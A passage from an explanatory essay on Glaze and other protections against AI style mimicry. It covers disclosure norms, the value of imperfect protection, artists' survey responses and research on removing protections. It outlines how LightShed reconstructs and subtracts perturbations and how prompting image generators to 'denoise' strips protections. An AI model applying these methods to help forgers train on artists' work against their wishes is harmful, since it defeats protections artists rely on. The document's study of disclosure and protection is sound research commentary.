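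These deadlines make sense if the maker can fix the flaw. Carlini gave adversarial examples, altered inputs that fool an image classifier, as a case where a deadline would not help. Researchers had failed to solve that problem in ten years, he said, so "another 90 days is not going to help you at all". He might still tell the maker out of courtesy, and the maker might add a filter against that attack. He also mentioned biologists who argue that a waiting period would be useless if someone worked out how to create a new pathogen. Carlini leaned towards the software custom because of his background, but said he had no good answer.

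Glaze falls somewhere between these cases. Hönig and colleagues gave the Chicago team advance notice, which allowed it to announce version 2.1 in its reply to the paper. The update may have helped protect new pictures. But while researchers wait quietly, artists keep posting work that they believe is safe, and forgers can keep saving copies of it. This is a reason to tell artists about a weakness immediately, even if the researchers hold back the method for a while.

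Carlini expected researchers to have "set processes" for flaws in AI systems within a year or two, which looks optimistic almost two years later. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and coordination centres that would pass reports to every affected company or agency. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they asked for different information and often didn't share it. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and many researchers did not know which systems existed. Working with collaborators including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the team built a shared form that can send one report to several organisations.

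Both proposals are mainly about getting a report to someone who can act on it. That would be useful, but it would not answer Carlini's harder question, because the maker of Glaze cannot recall pictures that people have already saved. Artists need the warning most, but the 32 organisations that Longpre and colleagues consulted did not include an artists' group.

### What an imperfect tool is worth

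The Glaze Project took the 2024 paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, while Hönig and colleagues had warned that such protection gives artists false confidence. A small example with hypothetical numbers helps show when each side is right.

Suppose that posting a picture is worth 10 to an artist, that a successful forgery costs the artist 100, and that the chance of someone attempting one is 0.3. If the protection fails against a fraction f of attempts, the value of posting is

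10 − (0.3 × 100 × f) = 10 − 30f.

| Protection fails | Expected loss | Value of posting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 3 | +7 |
| 8 times in 10 | 24 | −14 |
| Always (no protection) | 30 | −20 |

An artist who can keep the picture offline gets 0 that way, and so should post it only if the protection fails less than a third of the time. Suppose this artist believes that Glaze fails one time in ten, when it actually fails eight times in ten. The artist posts the picture expecting to gain 7, but loses 14 on average. Without Glaze the picture would have stayed offline, so the tool has done harm. The harm comes from the mistaken belief, because an artist who knew the true failure rate would keep the picture offline and lose nothing.

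An illustrator who has to post to find clients will post with or without Glaze, so even a tool that fails eight times in ten reduces the expected loss from 30 to 24. The Glaze Project's comparison with antivirus software works well here, as long as the gain of 6 outweighs the drawbacks of using the tool.

An imperfect tool can be worth having if artists know roughly how often it fails. The Glaze Project promised in its 2024 reply to be transparent and to help artists understand the risks. But artists can't tell from the sample pictures it published for version 2.1 whether the failure rate is closer to 10% or 80%.

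Whether publishing an attack helps depends heavily on what forgers already know. If they already use the method, the failure rate is 80% whether or not anyone publishes. Publication then does no further damage to old pictures, and it lets artists avoid an expected loss of 14 on each new picture they withhold.

If no forger knows the method or would ever find it, publishing it only does harm. The expected loss on a picture already online rises from 3 to 24. An artist who would have gained 7 by posting the next picture now keeps it offline, and the illustrator who must post faces the higher loss on each picture. Easy instructions might also tempt more people to try, which would raise the 0.3.

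Real cases lie between these two. The case for publishing grows stronger over time, because a forger can keep a picture on disk for years and has to learn of a working method only once. It is also stronger when the method is obvious, and noisy upscaling was simple enough that someone else would probably have found it.

### What artists know and do

The best evidence on how artists behave comes from a survey of 203 artists in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Zhao and Shan of the Glaze team. Of the artists surveyed, 87% earned money from their art and 83% had taken steps against generative AI. Of those who had taken steps, 71%, or about 120 people, used Glaze. Other common steps were posting less work and posting it at lower resolution. Many artists can therefore withhold some work, so the warning about false confidence is relevant to them.

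The survey also gives some support to the Glaze team's view that artists accept imperfect tools. Liu and colleagues asked about robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to ask automated crawlers to stay away. Among artists who hadn't heard of it before, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Even so, 47% of all the artists surveyed already used it or were interested in using it.

Artists can see why robots.txt might fail, since a company can ignore the request, but they can't easily tell whether Glaze has failed, because a glazed picture looks the same to them either way. The researchers also recruited through artists' professional networks, which may overstate how many artists use Glaze. The two sides disagree about whether Glaze leads people to post work they would otherwise have kept offline, and that can't be settled by counting users.

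Artists' public statements are mostly about AI companies, not the researchers who attack Glaze. In Cheddar's *Artists get creative to protect their work from generative AI*, Karla Ortiz, a concept artist whose work the Chicago team had used to test IMPRESS, called technology like Glaze key to protecting artists. She objected to companies that treat whatever artists post as their own and then compete with those artists for work.

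The Chicago team does not seem to have lost much goodwill because of the June 2024 attack. In October 2024 the Glaze Project accepted a Community Impact Award from the CAA, an artists' association, and wrote that it meant more than any other award the team had received. A year later a team member planned to bring about 500 WebGlaze invitations to a panel at Lightbox Expo. Artists clearly value having researchers on their side and have good reason to be grateful, but their support does not show that the tool works.

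### LightShed and the case for publishing

Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge and four colleagues presented *LightShed* in August 2025. It can recognise a protected picture as well as clean it. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain how. LightShed uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs something from the compressed version. Its developers trained it to ignore what the picture shows and reconstruct only the perturbation. LightShed then measures the entropy of this reconstruction, which is roughly the amount of information in it. An untouched picture should give an almost blank result. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the reconstruction:

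cleaned picture = protected picture − reconstructed perturbation.

LightShed works because protection tools leave similar patterns in many pictures. Martin and colleagues tested it on pictures altered with Glaze and with NightShade, and found that applying both tools to one picture made the changes easier to detect. An artist who uses both for extra protection may therefore make the picture easier for this kind of detector to spot.

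LightShed's best-known result is that it flagged 99.98% of pictures altered by NightShade without flagging any untouched ones. NightShade alters pictures so that a model trained on them confuses one thing with another, such as dogs with cats. The paper's abstract gives no rate for Glaze, so the 99.98% applies only to NightShade.

Detecting that a picture has been glazed does not necessarily harm the artist, because a company may then leave the picture out of its training data, as the artist wanted. The harm comes when a company removes the perturbation and trains on the picture anyway.

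Foerster told the University of Cambridge that "we must let creatives know that they are still at risk". Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of the Technical University of Darmstadt, another developer, described the work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with other researchers and artists. The team wrote in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that Glaze and NightShade offer "only a false sense of protection".

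The LightShed developers also argued that artists could not rely on AI companies to protect them. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image model that could imitate the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and people used it to make large numbers of pictures in that style. OpenAI then announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. The developers replied on the project's website that other companies might be less cooperative and that such safeguards can fail. This is a good argument for developing better protection, but it justifies publishing an attack only if publication leads to better tools or more cautious artists.

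The team releases LightShed's code only for research, to people who ask by email. This seems a sensible compromise, because artists can learn of the weakness from the announcement while a casual forger doesn't get a ready-to-run program. A skilled forger can still learn the method from the paper, but a warning published without its method would be hard to check, as Spawning's 2023 test showed.

LightShed may also be less general than its developers suggested. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried it on cat photographs protected with Mist, in a study of how well ordinary image generators can strip protection from pictures. They trained one generator on the cleaned photographs and another on unprotected photographs, then asked people to compare their pictures. People preferred the second generator's pictures in more than 85% of comparisons. Murtuza Jadliwala worked on both LightShed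 and this study, so the result is hard to dismiss as criticism from a rival.

### Newer image generators

The main finding of Pleimling and colleagues is that a forger may no longer need a special removal method. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short instruction such as "Denoise the image". The generators, trained on huge numbers of clean pictures, tended to redraw the image without the perturbation. The researchers used this approach against six protection schemes, including watermarks and tools that protect faces. Their GPT-4o editing cost about $73 in total.

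The experiment closest to the Glaze dispute used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them and used a CLIP classifier to identify the style of the resulting pictures. With the protection in place, Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions for 1.3% of the pictures. Cleaning the paintings with FLUX raised this to 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT, a specialised method. The effect is large, but the experiment covered a single famous artist and relied on the kind of automatic scoring that the Chicago team had criticised in IMPRESS.

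The experiment with cat photographs is a less convincing test of removal. Judges found the results of the GPT-4o method more suitable than pictures based on unprotected photographs in over 80% of comparisons. But GPT-4o is good at drawing attractive cats, and a forger who wants one illustrator's style needs the model to preserve peculiarities that it might remove. The judges also showed no significant preference on quality between pictures based on unprotected photographs and those based on photographs still protected by Mist, so Mist may have done little visible damage for the cleaning to undo.

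Pleimling and colleagues told the makers of the affected schemes before submitting the paper, then released their code publicly. Carlini had described a similar practice, in which researchers give notice mainly as a courtesy because the maker has no quick fix. Keeping Pleimling and colleagues' method secret would also protect artists less than keeping LightShed's code private, since a forger could easily think of asking an image generator to remove noise.

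They did not test Glaze. *StyleProtect* (2025) compares it with five other tools after ordinary JPEG compression, using a score for how closely the imitations matched the artist's style, where lower is better for the artist. Glaze scored 0.40, Mist 0.20 and the paper's own tool 0.26. Only PhotoGuard did worse than Glaze, at 0.42. The developers of a competing tool ran this comparison, and the scores don't show how many imitations a buyer would accept. It is still a poor result for Glaze, whose website says compression does not break it.

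Designers of protection tools can also adapt to newer generators. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes a protection against AI editing, and its developers computed versions for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX that beat earlier tools on nearly all the measures they used. However, editing a picture differs from copying a style, and artists would still have to apply any new protection before posting their work.

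### Glaze by late 2026

The Chicago team had promised a stronger update in June 2024. By September 2026 the Glaze Project was offering version 2.2, which it announced on its home page as supporting Nvidia's newer graphics cards. Artists with recent computers may need this update to run Glaze at all. The project did not mention stronger protection in the announcement, and it still attributed the changes "to resist a new attack" to version 2.1.

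The team announced a nonprofit called ETCH in December 2025. Lovelace reports in *Meet the computer scientist seeking to save human creativity* that Zhao is also expanding into detecting AI-generated music.

Artists still lack a way to find out how well Glaze protects a particular picture. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, developed a method that could let artists find this out for other tools. They protected 300 artworks with six protection methods at nine strengths and trained a model on each protected picture. The results varied widely between artworks, and pictures hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

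Their program, PATINA, makes one short attempt to protect a picture and uses the result to predict how well each method would work at each strength. It then recommends the weakest protection that should be good enough, or warns the artist that none will be. The researchers counted a picture as protected if about half the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. With a fixed limit on average visible change, using the same setting for every picture left 17.8% of them below that standard on one measure of style, including 48.4% of the quarter that were hardest to protect. PATINA reduced these figures to 3.8% and 3.0%.

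These figures are for a forger who does not clean the pictures first. When Kang and colleagues added strong purification, it removed most of the protection, and few pictures met the standard at any setting. In that case, a warning would be more useful than a stronger perturbation, because an artist who can do without publishing the picture still has time to withhold it. Glaze was not among the six methods the researchers tested.
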